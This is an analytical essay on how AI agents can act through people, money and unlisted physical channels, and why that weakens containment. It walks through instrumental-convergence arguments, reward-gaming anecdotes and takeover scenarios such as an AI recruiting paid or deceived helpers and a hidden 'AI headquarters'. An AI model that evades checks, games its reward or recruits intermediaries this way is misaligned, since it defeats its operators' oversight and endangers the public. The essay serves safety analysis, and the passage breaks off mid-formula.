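# AI agents that act through people, money and other indirect means, and why this makes them harder to contain

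## Designed actuators, other channels, and the argument in outline

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions according to how well it predicts they will serve a goal. The effects it can have depend partly on the equipment its builders gave it and partly on how the rest of the world responds. Suppose two programs have the same goal of keeping an office at 21 degrees. Both have a thermometer and a switch for an electric heater, but the second also has an email account and $200 to spend.

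On a mild day the two programs behave alike. On a very cold day the heater is too weak, so the program with only a switch leaves it on and the room stays at 17 degrees. The program with email and money can order a second heater, pay a handyman to seal the window, or ask the building manager to turn up the boiler, which the program can't control itself. It can also falsely tell the manager that the pipes are about to freeze, which might get a faster answer.

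To find the worst that the heater switch can do, an engineer has to study only a few cases: it stays on too long, stays off too long, or switches too often. There is no comparable list for the email account, because the effect of an email depends on who reads it and what that person can do.

### Terms

The heater switch and the email account are *designed actuators*, means of acting that the builders gave the system on purpose. Motors, text outputs and software tools are others. A *channel* is any path by which the system's behaviour can change something in the world, whether or not the builders intended it. Channels include every designed actuator, as well as undesigned paths such as the heat and radio noise a computer gives off as it works.

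An *indirect route* is a plan that reaches the goal by getting a person, firm, program or physical process to do what the system's own actuators cannot. An *intermediary* is a person, firm or other program that carries out a step of such a route (here, the building manager or the handyman).

*Containment* means limits on what a system can affect, whatever its goal. A common form is the *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a program's effects inside it. *Oversight* means people or programs checking what a system does, with the power to stop it. A sandbox fails if it has an opening, but an overseer that can see every opening can still fail, for example by approving an email without knowing what its reader will do next.

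It also matters whether the agent was given the means it uses, and for what purpose. Means are *granted* if the operator gave them for this use, *repurposed* if the operator gave them for another use, and *taken* if nobody gave them. Suppose the office program buys a second heater. The means are granted if the $200 it spends was for heating, and repurposed if the $200 was for stationery. They are taken if it charges the heater to a colleague's card number it found in the inbox.

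The purchase and its effect on the room are the same each time, but the remedy differs. Better protection of the card number would have stopped the last purchase, but not the one made with the stationery money, which the program already held. To prevent that one, the operator needs some way to restrict the money to its intended purpose. Where the operator granted the money for exactly this purchase, any fault lies in the goal or the instructions. These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an operator who writes "use whatever you need" has not specified what counts as another use.

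This classification is separate from whether the agent uses intermediaries. An agent can hire someone with money it was allowed to spend, and it can misuse a tool without involving anyone else.

### Why extra routes never lower the best score

Let *A* be the set of designed actions and *R(A)* the set of outcomes the agent can reach with them. Now suppose that person *i* will work for the agent at a price *c_i*, and that the agent has a budget *B*. It can hire any group *S* whose prices add up to no more than *B*, and the actions of everyone in that group join the set. Write *H(S)* for those added actions. The outcomes within reach are then

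*R(A, B)* = all outcomes in *R(A ∪ H(S))*, for every group *S* with total price ≤ *B*.

Hiring nobody is always affordable, so everything in *R(A)* is also in *R(A, B)*. For any score *u* that the agent is trying to raise, it follows that

max of *u* over *R(A, B)* ≥ max of *u* over *R(A)*.

The inequality holds because adding outcomes to a set cannot lower the highest score in it. If the score also counts money, we subtract each group's price from its score, and the inequality still holds because the empty group costs nothing. The agent does strictly better whenever some affordable group makes an outcome reachable that, after subtracting the group's price, scores higher than everything in *R(A)*.

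The set can grow quickly. With twenty freelancers at $50 each and a budget of $200, the agent can hire from none to four of them, which makes 6,196 possible groups.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the same result for whole plans. Adding plans to an agent's options cannot lower the best expected value available to it, though it may leave that value unchanged. This requires that the agent's model of the world, its objective and its history so far stay fixed, and that every old plan remain available with no added penalty and the same value. The result does not establish whether a trained system would use the new options well.

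Those conditions are easy to break. Getting money takes time, and people react to an agent that has some. A building manager who used to answer a program's polite requests may grow suspicious once it starts paying handymen, making polite requests less useful. Sienicki and Sienicki note more generally that acquiring resources can provoke responses, and that an accurate calculation has to include them.

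A more important limit is that the inequality measures the agent's score, not harm to people. If the score captured everything people cared about, extra routes would be beneficial. Harm follows only if the goal is wrong or leaves something out.

### A shop, a rating and $1,000

Take an agent whose task is to raise a shop's customer rating. Three things would do it.

| Option | Price | Change in rating | Acceptable to the owner? |
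|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the shop's page | $0 | +0.1 | Yes |
| Answer complaints | $0 | +0.2 | Yes |
| Buy 500 fake reviews at $2 each | $1,000 | +0.9 | No |

Suppose the agent has time for only one of them. With no money, it answers complaints, for a gain of 0.2. With $1,000 and the same goal, its best choice is the fake reviews, for a gain of 0.9, and the complaints go unanswered.

If there is time for everything and the effects add up, the agent without money takes a shop from 3.6 to 3.9, a gain of 0.3, and the agent with money takes it to 4.8, a gain of 1.2. The agent with money still does the honest work, but three quarters of its improvement is fake.

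Nor does it take the full $1,000 to tip the choice. If each review adds an equal share of the 0.9, then 112 reviews, at $224, already beat answering complaints. (Real ratings are averages and would not climb in a straight line, so the exact figure means little.)

The owner wanted satisfied customers and used the rating as a stand-in for them. The stand-in was flawed from the start, but it did no damage while the agent had no money, because both available ways to raise the rating were also good for customers. The budget exposed the flaw by letting the agent buy fake reviews. Suppose the owner values answered complaints at +0.2 and fake reviews at −0.5, since fake reviews mislead buyers and could get the shop thrown off the platform. The budget then raises the agent's score from 0.2 to 0.9 and lowers the owner's result from 0.2 to −0.5. The inequality keeps the agent's score from falling, but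 not the owner's result.

Sienicki and Sienicki say the defect exists when at least one plan with the top score lies outside the set of plans that people would accept. A mismatch between the specified score and the human objective is not enough, because a score that doubles every human valuation and adds three would still pick the same plans. In the shop, with one job to do, the defect is absent at a budget of zero but present at $1,000.

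The owner could easily fix this with a penalty of more than 0.7 on bought reviews, which would send the agent back to the complaints. But the penalty would not cover refunds offered in exchange for five stars, or anything else the owner failed to think of, and the number of these gaps grows with the range of things the agent can pay for.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put generally, the case against relying on actuator limits goes like this:

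1. Limits on designed actuators bound only a system's direct effects.
2. Other people and other systems respond to its outputs.
3. Money and labour convert into almost any action.
4. A planner that models those responses will use them when it pays to do so.
5. A check at the actuator has only an ordinary message or payment to examine, and not its result.

So if a system can send messages or spend money, can plan well in the wider world, and has a goal that leaves something out, it is more dangerous than you would expect from its list of actuators. Removing actuators helps less than it appears to, unless the system also loses the ability to send messages and spend money.

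Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute, since emails are meant to get a response. Premise 3 depends on the word "almost", because some services are not for sale at any price the agent can pay, and people refuse, ask questions or report what they have seen. People raised the same objections to the old thought experiment about an AI with only an internet connection.

Premise 5 is true of checks that stop at the actuator. In the shop, the agent sends a supplier a short message and a payment of $1,000. A filter that blocks larger sums lets the payment through, and one that scans for threats or malicious code lets the message through. Someone who looked up what the supplier sells would catch the problem in a minute. The premise therefore doesn't rule out checks that follow the payment further, though these take more time as the number of payments grows.

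Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which conflates the claim that money and helpers would be useful to the agent with the claim that the agent will try to get them.

### Money as an instrumental subgoal

An *instrumental subgoal* is something an agent seeks because it helps with a further goal, as money helps with most goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro set out an early form of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include self-protection and acquiring resources. "Drive" here refers to a pattern of behaviour and implies no feelings.

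Omohundro's standing example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power, and it would play better with chess books and human tutors, both of which cost money. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) reasons that the robot therefore acquires the subgoals of getting computers and money, which could lead it to break into machines or rob banks. Where other people hold the resources, the methods he lists range from trade and manipulation to theft and murder. The robot's goal gives it no reason to prefer one method over another except how well each works.

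In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), Omohundro also considered designers who forbid a system to modify its own code or give it a revulsion to doing so. He said a capable system would "treat any barriers as problems to solve" and might build proxy agents to run the computations it could not run itself. The system would then be acting indirectly, through agents the ban does not cover.

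*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a further difficulty with proxies. An agent with a large goal may spend much of its effort on a subgoal, such as making money, and may set up a sub-agent for that alone. Because the sub-agent isn't working toward the larger goal, it may propose plans that seem only to make money but would wreck that goal.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns Omohundro's verbal argument into a formal model. The model's universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's available actions in each region depend on the resources it assigns there. More resources mean more available actions, so resources are "never detrimental". Suppose the agent does not care about the condition of one region. If it can extract resources there without lasting loss, and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than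 it could achieve without outside resources, then every optimal strategy involves extracting them. In the paper's toy example, the agent can burn bits of information in one region to change bits in another. When the other regions hold enough bits worth changing, it burns all the bits, or all but one, in any region it has no preference about.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model also covers an agent that does care about the region, up to some amount Δ. The agent still extracts the region's resources as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than Δ. Similarly, it trades only as long as trading yields more than taking would. They acknowledge that their agent is an ideal maximiser, close to all-knowing, and that the model does not show when a real, limited program would start to behave this way.

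The main objection can be stated in terms of Δ. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that certain things would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue them. Money would help with many of his own goals, he writes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. In the model's terms, his Δ for robbing banks is very large. Thorstad argues that concluding AI will disempower humanity requires showing that artificial agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, and he finds that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems show this.

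Part of his evidence that language models have scruples of this kind is thin. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible reasons, but an answer to a hypothetical question in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent that can use a payment card would do halfway through a long task.

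His logical point still stands, but the argument about indirect routes assumes much less than the one he attacks. It requires only that agents sometimes take an easy route their operator would have refused, not that they seek world domination. Among people, too, minor misconduct such as buying a review is more common than serious crime such as bank robbery. Still, the fact that a route would help an agent doesn't show that the agent will take it, and only observing actual agents can settle that.

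Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, examines how far pure theory can answer that question. He treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. He assumes nothing is known about the agent's goals and models them as randomly generated. If such an agent must choose between two positions, and one allows everything the other does and more, it will more likely than not choose the one that allows more. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses the larger with probability 1. With some idealisation, all-purpose resources like money come close to meeting this second condition.

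One possible objection is that this is a tautology. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, says of a similar definition that abilities without cost are never a disadvantage because of what "without cost" means. Tarsney answers that his result also covers costs. An agent that gains in every direction will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get into the stronger position. He concedes that real options seldom compare so neatly, because most choices close off something that another choice would have kept open. He also concedes that the theory may predict little in a world of many strong actors, where chasing power is risky. He does not claim that the goals of actual AI systems resemble random ones.

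For premise 4, the theory establishes that money and helpers are useful under broad conditions. But how often an agent seeks them depends on its other values, what it must give up to get them, and how it expects people to respond.

### Where the agent ends and the world begins

Everything so far assumes that we can write down the set *A*. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt this by comparing two agents. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. Emmy is "playing real life". She is part of the world she is trying to change, smaller than it and made of the same materials. They call agents like Alexei *dualistic* and agents like Emmy *embedded*. Among other features, an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels.

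Most formal theories of rational choice describe an agent like Alexei, and so does a typical safety case, which lists the agent's tools and analyses each one. Every AI system built so far is in Emmy's position, because it runs on physical hardware in a room, on a network and among people.

Even a clean boundary would not be enough. The essay *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* sets out a formal version of Alexei's situation, with fixed sets of actions and observations, and applies it to an agent that aims to maximise the number of paperclips in the universe. The agent observes the images on one computer screen and acts through keystrokes and mouse movements. The boundary is sharp, but the goal still extends to everything a keyboard can set in motion, including orders, payments and requests to people. A thermostat also has a small set of actions, but the essay describes its concern as the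 temperature in a tiny region around its sensors. The two differ in how much of the world their goals cover and how much of it they can plan over.

Premise 1 therefore has two gaps. First, an agent, whether dualistic or embedded, can use a listed actuator to cause effects far beyond it, as the office program did with its email account. Second, if the agent is embedded, the list may be incomplete. The same essay describes boundaries between agent and environment as "part of the map, not the territory". Builders draw them to make a design manageable, and physics does not enforce them. Even a system that cannot plan can use an unlisted channel, as engineers learned from an evolved circuit that used its own wiring as an antenna.

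## An evolved circuit that used its own wiring as an antenna

The circuit came from the University of Sussex, where engineers let a computer program design electronics by trial and error. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for an oscillator, a circuit that generates a steady repeating wave. Some of the circuits that scored well generated no such wave, and instead seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

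### How the search worked

The search program was a genetic algorithm, which stores each candidate design as a string of numbers and begins with a random batch. It tests and scores every design, then builds the next batch mostly from the high scorers, swapping sections between pairs of strings and changing a few numbers at random. *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) reports that the program repeated this cycle for several thousand generations. The program had no model of how a circuit works, so only the scores guided its search.

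Engineers often run such tests in simulation, but Layzell built every candidate in hardware. His "evolvable motherboard" was a board of electronic switches into which he plugged ten transistors. Each string of numbers specified which switches were open or closed, and so how the transistors were connected. The board had about 1,500 switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). A PC could set them all in less than a thousandth of a second.

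A conventional oscillator keeps time with a capacitor, which stores charge and releases it through a resistor at a known rate. Large capacitors are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell wanted a circuit that oscillated at exactly 25,000 cycles a second (25 kHz) without one.

For each candidate, the PC waited 5 milliseconds for the measuring equipment to settle and then took 20 readings over 2 milliseconds. Let *a* be the average strength of the output, *f* its average frequency, and *f_min* and *f_max* the lowest and highest frequencies among the readings. The score was

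*a* + *k* × (*f_min* / *f_max*) × (*f_target* − |*f_target* − *f*|) if *f* was above 60 Hz, and just *a* otherwise.

The constant *k* converts frequency to volts, so that the 25 kHz target corresponds to 3. A perfectly steady 25 kHz wave therefore scores 3 plus its strength. An unsteady signal that averages 20 kHz, with a lowest reading at 80% of its highest, scores 0.8 × 2.4 = 1.92 plus its strength.

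Layzell first tried rewarding only genuine oscillation, but ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to improve on. The formula therefore rewarded any output, even noise. Its 60 Hz threshold was meant to keep out mains hum, the 50 Hz signal that British wiring leaks into nearby electronics. The experimenters had anticipated that one signal from the building, but no term in the formula depended on where a wave came from, and the laboratory's PCs were giving off signals well above 60 Hz.

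### The radio

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency and with an output of at least 100 millivolts. Bird and Layzell call them the first oscillators evolved in hardware to reach their target.

Other circuits had high scores but looked wrong on an oscilloscope, which plots voltage over time. Their output was only 10 to 50 millivolts, and its frequency kept changing. The signal had been steady enough to score well during the 2 milliseconds that were measured.

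To receive radio, a circuit needs an aerial and an extremely high input impedance, meaning that it draws almost no current from the faint signal. The copper tracks printed on the board served as the aerial. They led to an open switch, which had an impedance of at least 100 million ohms. The switch was a working part of the receiver, even though a wiring diagram would show it as a break in the circuit.

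Bird and Layzell confirmed the high impedance with a test. In many of the circuits that didn't oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand close, stayed up while the hand was there, and fell if the person was earthed. Graham-Rowe adds that it took exhaustive testing to identify a long track as the antenna. It remained unclear how the evolutionary search had arrived at it, though Bird guessed that it was through "one sudden key mutation".

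The evidence that the signals came from the PCs is less direct. Bird and Layzell write that "it seems" some circuits had amplified them, and they report no trial with the PCs switched off. Later accounts are more specific than the original paper. Graham-Rowe describes a single winning circuit, and Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) report a near-perfect score for it in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour. Bird and Layzell report only that "some circuits" had "high fitness", and they give no count. The radio explanation fits everything they observed, but the experiment doesn't show how often a search ends this way.

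The journal *Leonardo*, which published the 2003 article, later corrected a sentence to attribute the aerial to the circuits. An editorial change had made the sentence read "We achieved this", as if the researchers had built the aerial.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

Adrian Thompson, also at Sussex, had already found a different kind of unlisted connection, this one inside a chip. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment on a chip whose small logic units, or cells, a computer can rewire. The search could use a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which 1,800 bits described completely. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other.

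The task is easy with a clock, but Thompson provided no clock or outside timing components. A signal crosses a cell in a few billionths of a second, while the tones repeat every thousandth or ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task couldn't be done this way.

He ran a population of 50 designs for about 5,000 generations and tested each design for five seconds. The whole experiment, about 250,000 trials, took two to three weeks. The best early design put out a constant 5 volts whatever the input. By generation 220, the best design was mostly copying its input to its output, and by about generation 4,100, the last visible errors had disappeared.

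Thompson then worked out which cells mattered. He first traced every path of wires and cells that could lead to the output and dropped everything else, which left about half the cells and wires. Separately, a program picked cells at random and froze each one at a constant value. If the circuit did worse, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell frozen. At the end, 32 cells were still needed.

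The two methods gave different results for some of the 32 cells, which had no connected path to the output but made the circuit worse when frozen. For most of these cells the effect was small, such as stray pulses or a short delay. But freezing the result of one cell near the bottom right corner degraded the circuit severely, even though none of its neighbours took that result as an input. Thompson suggested that such cells acted on their neighbours through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. An engineer checking the chip from its wiring diagram would have removed them as unused.

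### What the designers' list left out

The designers listed the motherboard's components as ten transistors, a set of switches, a power supply and an output, but the radio and other evolved circuits also depended on things outside that list. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while his oscilloscope was plugged in, because current was draining to earth through it. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. They worked again after the PC set them up afresh, whether or not the iron was on, but failed if the PC set the switches in a different order.

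Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) has a similar story from NASA, where Jason Lohn led a group working on evolved hardware. Sometimes a faulty wire had been powering the circuits during the search, and repairing it often made the most promising ones fail.

In all these cases the surroundings influenced the circuit, whereas a channel, as defined earlier, runs from a system's behaviour out into the world. The radio still bears on containment because the signal it picked up came from the laboratory's PCs. Nobody had designed them as transmitters, but they radiated strongly enough for ten transistors and some copper track to pick up the signal. An inventory of a PC's outputs would normally list the screen, the speakers and the network port, but not these radio emissions.

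Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced anything like the radio. A programmer has to specify in advance every way the simulated surroundings can affect the device, so the search can combine only those effects. Similarly, an AI agent can pass every trial in a simulated office and still have ways of acting in a real office that the simulation left out.

Simulations also have unlisted paths, which come from their code rather than from physics. Dharna and colleagues describe one in the video game StarCraft II. Researchers trained software agents by trial and error to command small groups of soldiers, and the agents' scores rose as hoped. Jakob Foerster, who supplied the account, says the agents had learned to run out of the area where they had control. The game then handed their soldiers to its built-in opponent program, which was fairly good at fighting and won the battles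 for them. The agents were winning indirectly, through another program, without having planned to delegate. The researchers closed this route by changing what happened at the area's boundary.

### Search without a plan

Neither Sussex search had a model of radio, power supplies or anything else. Bird and Layzell name one earlier device that acquired a sense nobody had designed into it, and it didn't use a computer. In 1958 the British cybernetician Gordon Pask put electrodes in a dish of iron salt solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. When the device responded as he wanted, he supplied more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day it could distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one.

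So a system can come to depend on an unlisted channel without wanting anything, as long as some process keeps whatever scores well and the designers don't fully understand how the hardware behaves. This supports the earlier doubt about whether anyone can list all of an agent's possible actions, but it isn't evidence about whether an agent will seek out people and money.

The evidence suggests that if a search can reach a high-scoring route its designers didn't list, they shouldn't count on the search missing it. Dharna and colleagues go much further, writing that a system able to reach its goal by going outside the intended sandbox "will do so", and they extend this to human helpers. Their cases don't support a claim that strong, because they chose them for being surprising, and in Layzell's experiment half the runs produced the oscillator he had asked for.

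### What changes when the system can plan

Few channels were within reach of the process that evolved the radio. A genetic algorithm can't select for the use of a channel until chance produces a circuit that uses it at least faintly. That use also has to raise the circuit's score at once, or the design will probably die out. Layzell's first attempts failed because they lacked this first step. The finished circuit was even more limited, since it was a fixed arrangement of switches and couldn't search for anything.

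A planner with a model of people and markets can assess a route that nobody has tried. If the office program from the first section has a model that includes managers and boilers, it can work out that a building manager could turn up the boiler, without sending thousands of random emails to find out. A planner can also accept a temporary loss. Ordering a heater today uses up money and leaves the room just as cold until the heater arrives on Thursday, so a search that kept only what raised today's temperature would reject that plan.

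Even a little knowledge borrowed from another model may widen an agent's search. Dharna and colleagues describe agents trained on NetHack, an old dungeon game, with rewards based on a language model's judgements of progress. The task was to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agents were scored as succeeding 40% of the time, but they did it by staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations, which make monsters appear to change shape at random. Often a monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the program that checked for success accepted it. Earlier methods had never found this trick. The researchers guessed that the language model's guidance had led the agents to rarer parts of the game.

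The other difference shows when conditions change. The oscillators that failed with the soldering iron couldn't detect the change or try anything else. A radio circuit would presumably lose its signal if someone switched off the PCs. Thompson measured perfect behaviour from his circuit over a range of ten degrees, although *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) repeats the common account that it worked only at the laboratory's temperature. He tested it beyond that range with a 60-watt bulb and then with the windows open on a cool evening, and the output was wrong for a small fraction of the time.

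When he moved the circuit to another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7%. Evolving it there for another 100 generations restored perfect performance, which took about seven hours at five seconds a test.

A planner can do both jobs in one run. If the manager ignores the office program's email, the program can detect that the room is still cold and write to the handyman. Metal shielding around the motherboard would probably have stopped the circuit from acting as a radio, and a test much longer than 2 milliseconds would have exposed its unsteady signal. But blocking the manager's address only moves the program to its next-best plan, which may also be one the operator would refuse.

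Planning has a weakness that physical search lacks, because a plan can fail when the model behind it is wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller inside a neural network's simulation of the video game Doom. The controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that such a policy fails in the actual game because it exploits mistakes in the model. Every radio circuit, by contrast, had already worked on a real board in a real room. An agent that plans around people can make the same kind of mistake, for instance by counting on a manager who never reads his email. But it can also learn from getting no reply and correct its model before it tries the next person.

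## The thought experiment of an AI with only an internet connection

The office program cannot seal a window itself, but it can email a handyman to do it. Writers on AI risk have long asked how much a far more capable system could achieve this way if it could act only through the internet and had a goal people would want to stop it from reaching. No system has come close to doing what they describe, so the dispute is about which steps are plausible.

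### An order, a parcel and a pair of hands

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky drafted the best-known version in 2006 for a chapter called *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The AI in his story thinks far faster and better than any person. It solves a hard design problem through thought alone, then emails orders to commercial laboratories, which make materials to a customer's specification and send them by courier. It also finds one person online whom it can pay, blackmail or fool into receiving the parcels and combining their contents. This produces a crude manufacturing device that the AI can instruct. The device builds a better one, and soon the AI no longer needs human help.

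Email is the only way the AI in this story was designed to act on the world. It uses the laboratories and the helper as intermediaries, and each does one job that looks ordinary. A laboratory fills a paid order, and the helper follows instructions that come with a cover story. Neither would learn the purpose of the work without finding out what the other was doing.

Yudkowsky guesses that the sequence might take about a week. In that time, an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would do about 19,000 years' worth of thinking, so couriers and human hands would be extremely slow by its standards. He therefore assumes it would aim for "rapid infrastructure", a way of acting on the physical world quickly and on a large scale, and would need the helper only until it had this.

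The story assumes the AI is enormously capable. Its design has to work with little or no chance to test it, and the AI has to pick suppliers and a helper who won't ask the wrong questions. Yudkowsky says the scenario is imagined and that a cleverer mind might find a better way. He also warns against the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a story more likely as it gains detail, when each detail can only make it less likely. An AI is at least as likely to get physical work done by some means as it is to get it done through a courier and a paid helper.

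His broader claim is that a capable system would combine whatever abilities it had, as a hacker combines several small weaknesses to take over a computer. If one path were blocked, it would choose another. He also argues that designers should plan for a far more capable AI than they expect. "Absolute power is a conservative engineering assumption", he writes. Making that assumption exposes designs that are safe only while the AI is weak. Someone can accept it for design purposes and still think the mail-order story very unlikely.

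### Abilities that stand in for one another

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the mail-order scenario in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), as part of a wider account of "cognitive superpowers". These are six abilities at a level far beyond that of humans: improving one's own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, inventing technology and making money. None of them requires a body. A system that can learn does not need all six at the start, because it can develop the ones it lacks, which Bostrom describes as within its "indirect reach".

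A discussion of that chapter on the forum LessWrong, *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, describes how one ability can replace another. A system with extraordinary powers of persuasion could get human AI researchers to improve it. A system with only ordinary persuasion might do the same with enough money, which it could get through business or hacking. Removing one dangerous skill may therefore not make a system safe. But most of these substitutions need somebody's cooperation, since researchers have to accept the job and customers have to buy something.

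Another participant in the discussion worried about systems that are brilliant in only one field, such as finance or war planning. Such a system could do harm from inside a hedge fund or a national military, where its instructions would look like normal business. The intermediaries would be members of the organization with a duty to carry out the plan, so they would have less reason than a stranger to report a strange request.

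Bostrom bases his case for such large effects from intelligence partly on human history. He argues that people dominate other species because slightly better mental faculties let them pass on culture. The LessWrong discussion suggests that the cause could be a more specific talent for storing and sharing information, rather than general intelligence. If so, a single highly intelligent system would gain less from its intelligence than Bostrom expects, and would depend more on what people already know and own.

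Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All* (2025), written with Nate Soares, a co-author of the resource-extraction model described earlier. As the subtitle indicates, the book's argument again depends on AI having abilities beyond the human level.

### Numbers in place of genius

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, dropped that assumption in "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", a 2022 essay on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside why AI systems would want to overthrow humanity, supposes that they do and that they cooperate, and asks whether they could succeed. He assumes that each one can do whatever a skilled person working remotely from a computer can do, and no more.

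Their advantage is numbers. Karnofsky assumes that the first such system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10^30 computing operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The computing power used for training could then run copies for

10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 317 million years.

That is enough to run roughly 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's five billion working-age people. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and run more copies.

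The calculation doesn't address who would pay for the computing power. At the 2021 price of about $1 for 10^17 operations, the training run alone would cost $10 trillion, a tenth of that year's world output, so the scenario requires computing to become much cheaper. When Karnofsky reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter asked what would happen if the developer had already spent 99% of its budget on training. Karnofsky replied that once the system had proved so valuable, its owner could probably raise the same amount again to run it.

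The copies would be hard to organise. A firm that hired a thousand researchers overnight would have to decide who did what, and 300 million copies would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Their inventions would also need prototypes, trials, permits and factories before they had much effect. These delays would make the first year less dramatic than the number of copies suggests, but they don't refute the argument, because even a few million skilled workers acting together would be a formidable opponent.

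The copies run on machines that people can switch off, so Karnofsky argues that they would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could operate safely. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of good treatment later. Because the allies would own or rent the site, it would officially be human property, and the authorities might see only a company renting a lot of servers. He thinks restricting AI to a few copies wouldn't remove the danger, because one system that got free and found a few allies could have them rent computers for more copies.

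Yudkowsky had considered AI of this kind in 2008. He thought that one system with the mind of a human genius would be about as dangerous as a hostile human genius, and that several would make the conflict resemble one between tribes. Karnofsky's scenario resembles the second case, but with a very large number of AIs. It requires less capable AI than the mail-order story but much more help from people. Yudkowsky's AI needs one person to do a short job, and that person need not know an AI is behind it, while Karnofsky's AIs need allies to hold property for months or years, and some of those allies would know they were working for AIs.

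### Slow work, refusals and records

Physical work takes time, however fast an AI thinks. A courier can deliver only a small amount of material in a few days, far less than an AI would need to compete with governments and armies. Yudkowsky avoids this limit by having the first device build its successors, so his story depends on whether anyone could make such a device from a design and a few parcels. That might take years of laboratory work with trained staff and special equipment. Karnofsky's scenario allows for years of delay, but more people would have a chance to notice what the AI was doing in that time.

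People can also refuse or ask questions, and they can tell someone else. An AI can answer a refusal by writing to another person, and the mail-order story needs only one to agree. But each new message also risks reaching someone who reports it. Suppose that a fraction *a* of the people it contacts agree to help and a fraction *r* report it to someone who can stop it, while the rest ignore it. If the AI can keep writing for as long as it likes, the chance that it finds a helper before anyone reports it is

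*a* / (*a* + *r*).

If 2% of the people the AI contacts agree to help and 1% report it, its chance of recruiting someone before anyone reports it is 67%. If 1% agree and 5% report it, the chance falls to 17%. Once the AI can reach a large number of people, reaching more barely changes these chances, so a billion email addresses wouldn't make up for a plan that more people would report than help with.

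An AI could improve its odds of finding a helper before someone reports it by choosing people who already trust it. Karnofsky raised this in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2025, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. By then he worked at the AI company Anthropic, whose president is his wife. He asked what would happen if 1% or 10% of the population were completely loyal to an AI companion and would do whatever it wanted. If 20% of the people a companion asked agreed to help and 1% reported it, its chance of finding a helper first would be about 95%. Human intermediaries are therefore a useful check only if they are willing to report an AI's requests.

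Payments and rentals leave lasting records, and some suppliers check orders and customers before shipping. But a bank record is of little use until someone has a reason to look at it, and in Karnofsky's scenario the lease is in a real person's name. A three-month investigation would be too late in Yudkowsky's one-week scenario, but it could still stop a headquarters that takes three years to build.

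People also disagree about what would happen after a warning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act in time. He points to civil wars, in which fighting spreads quickly once the rebels see a chance of winning together. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of his essay replied that humans could unite just as suddenly, because an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, whereas civil wars divide people with competing interests. The commenter didn't think this settled the matter, because humanity has a mixed record on global problems.

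### The arithmetic of a chain

All these objections lower the chance that some step succeeds. To see how much that matters, suppose a plan like the mail-order one has six steps. The design must be right, a supplier must accept the order, and the goods must arrive as specified. Then a person must agree to help and must follow the instructions correctly, and the product must work. If each step has an 80% chance of success and the steps are independent, the chance that all six succeed is

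0.8^6 = 0.262, or about 26%.

A plan of fairly easy steps therefore fails about three times in four. With ten steps, the chance of success drops to 11%. This is the strongest argument a sceptic can draw from the arithmetic, and it is consistent with Yudkowsky's own warning about detailed stories.

The AI is much more likely to succeed if it can try repeatedly. The probability that ten independent attempts all fail is 0.738^10, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 95%. With unlimited attempts, success is practically certain.

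But a failed attempt may attract attention. A supplier might call the police about a strange order, or a helper might post the messages online. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that people notice a failed attempt and end the whole effort. With unlimited attempts, the overall chance of success is

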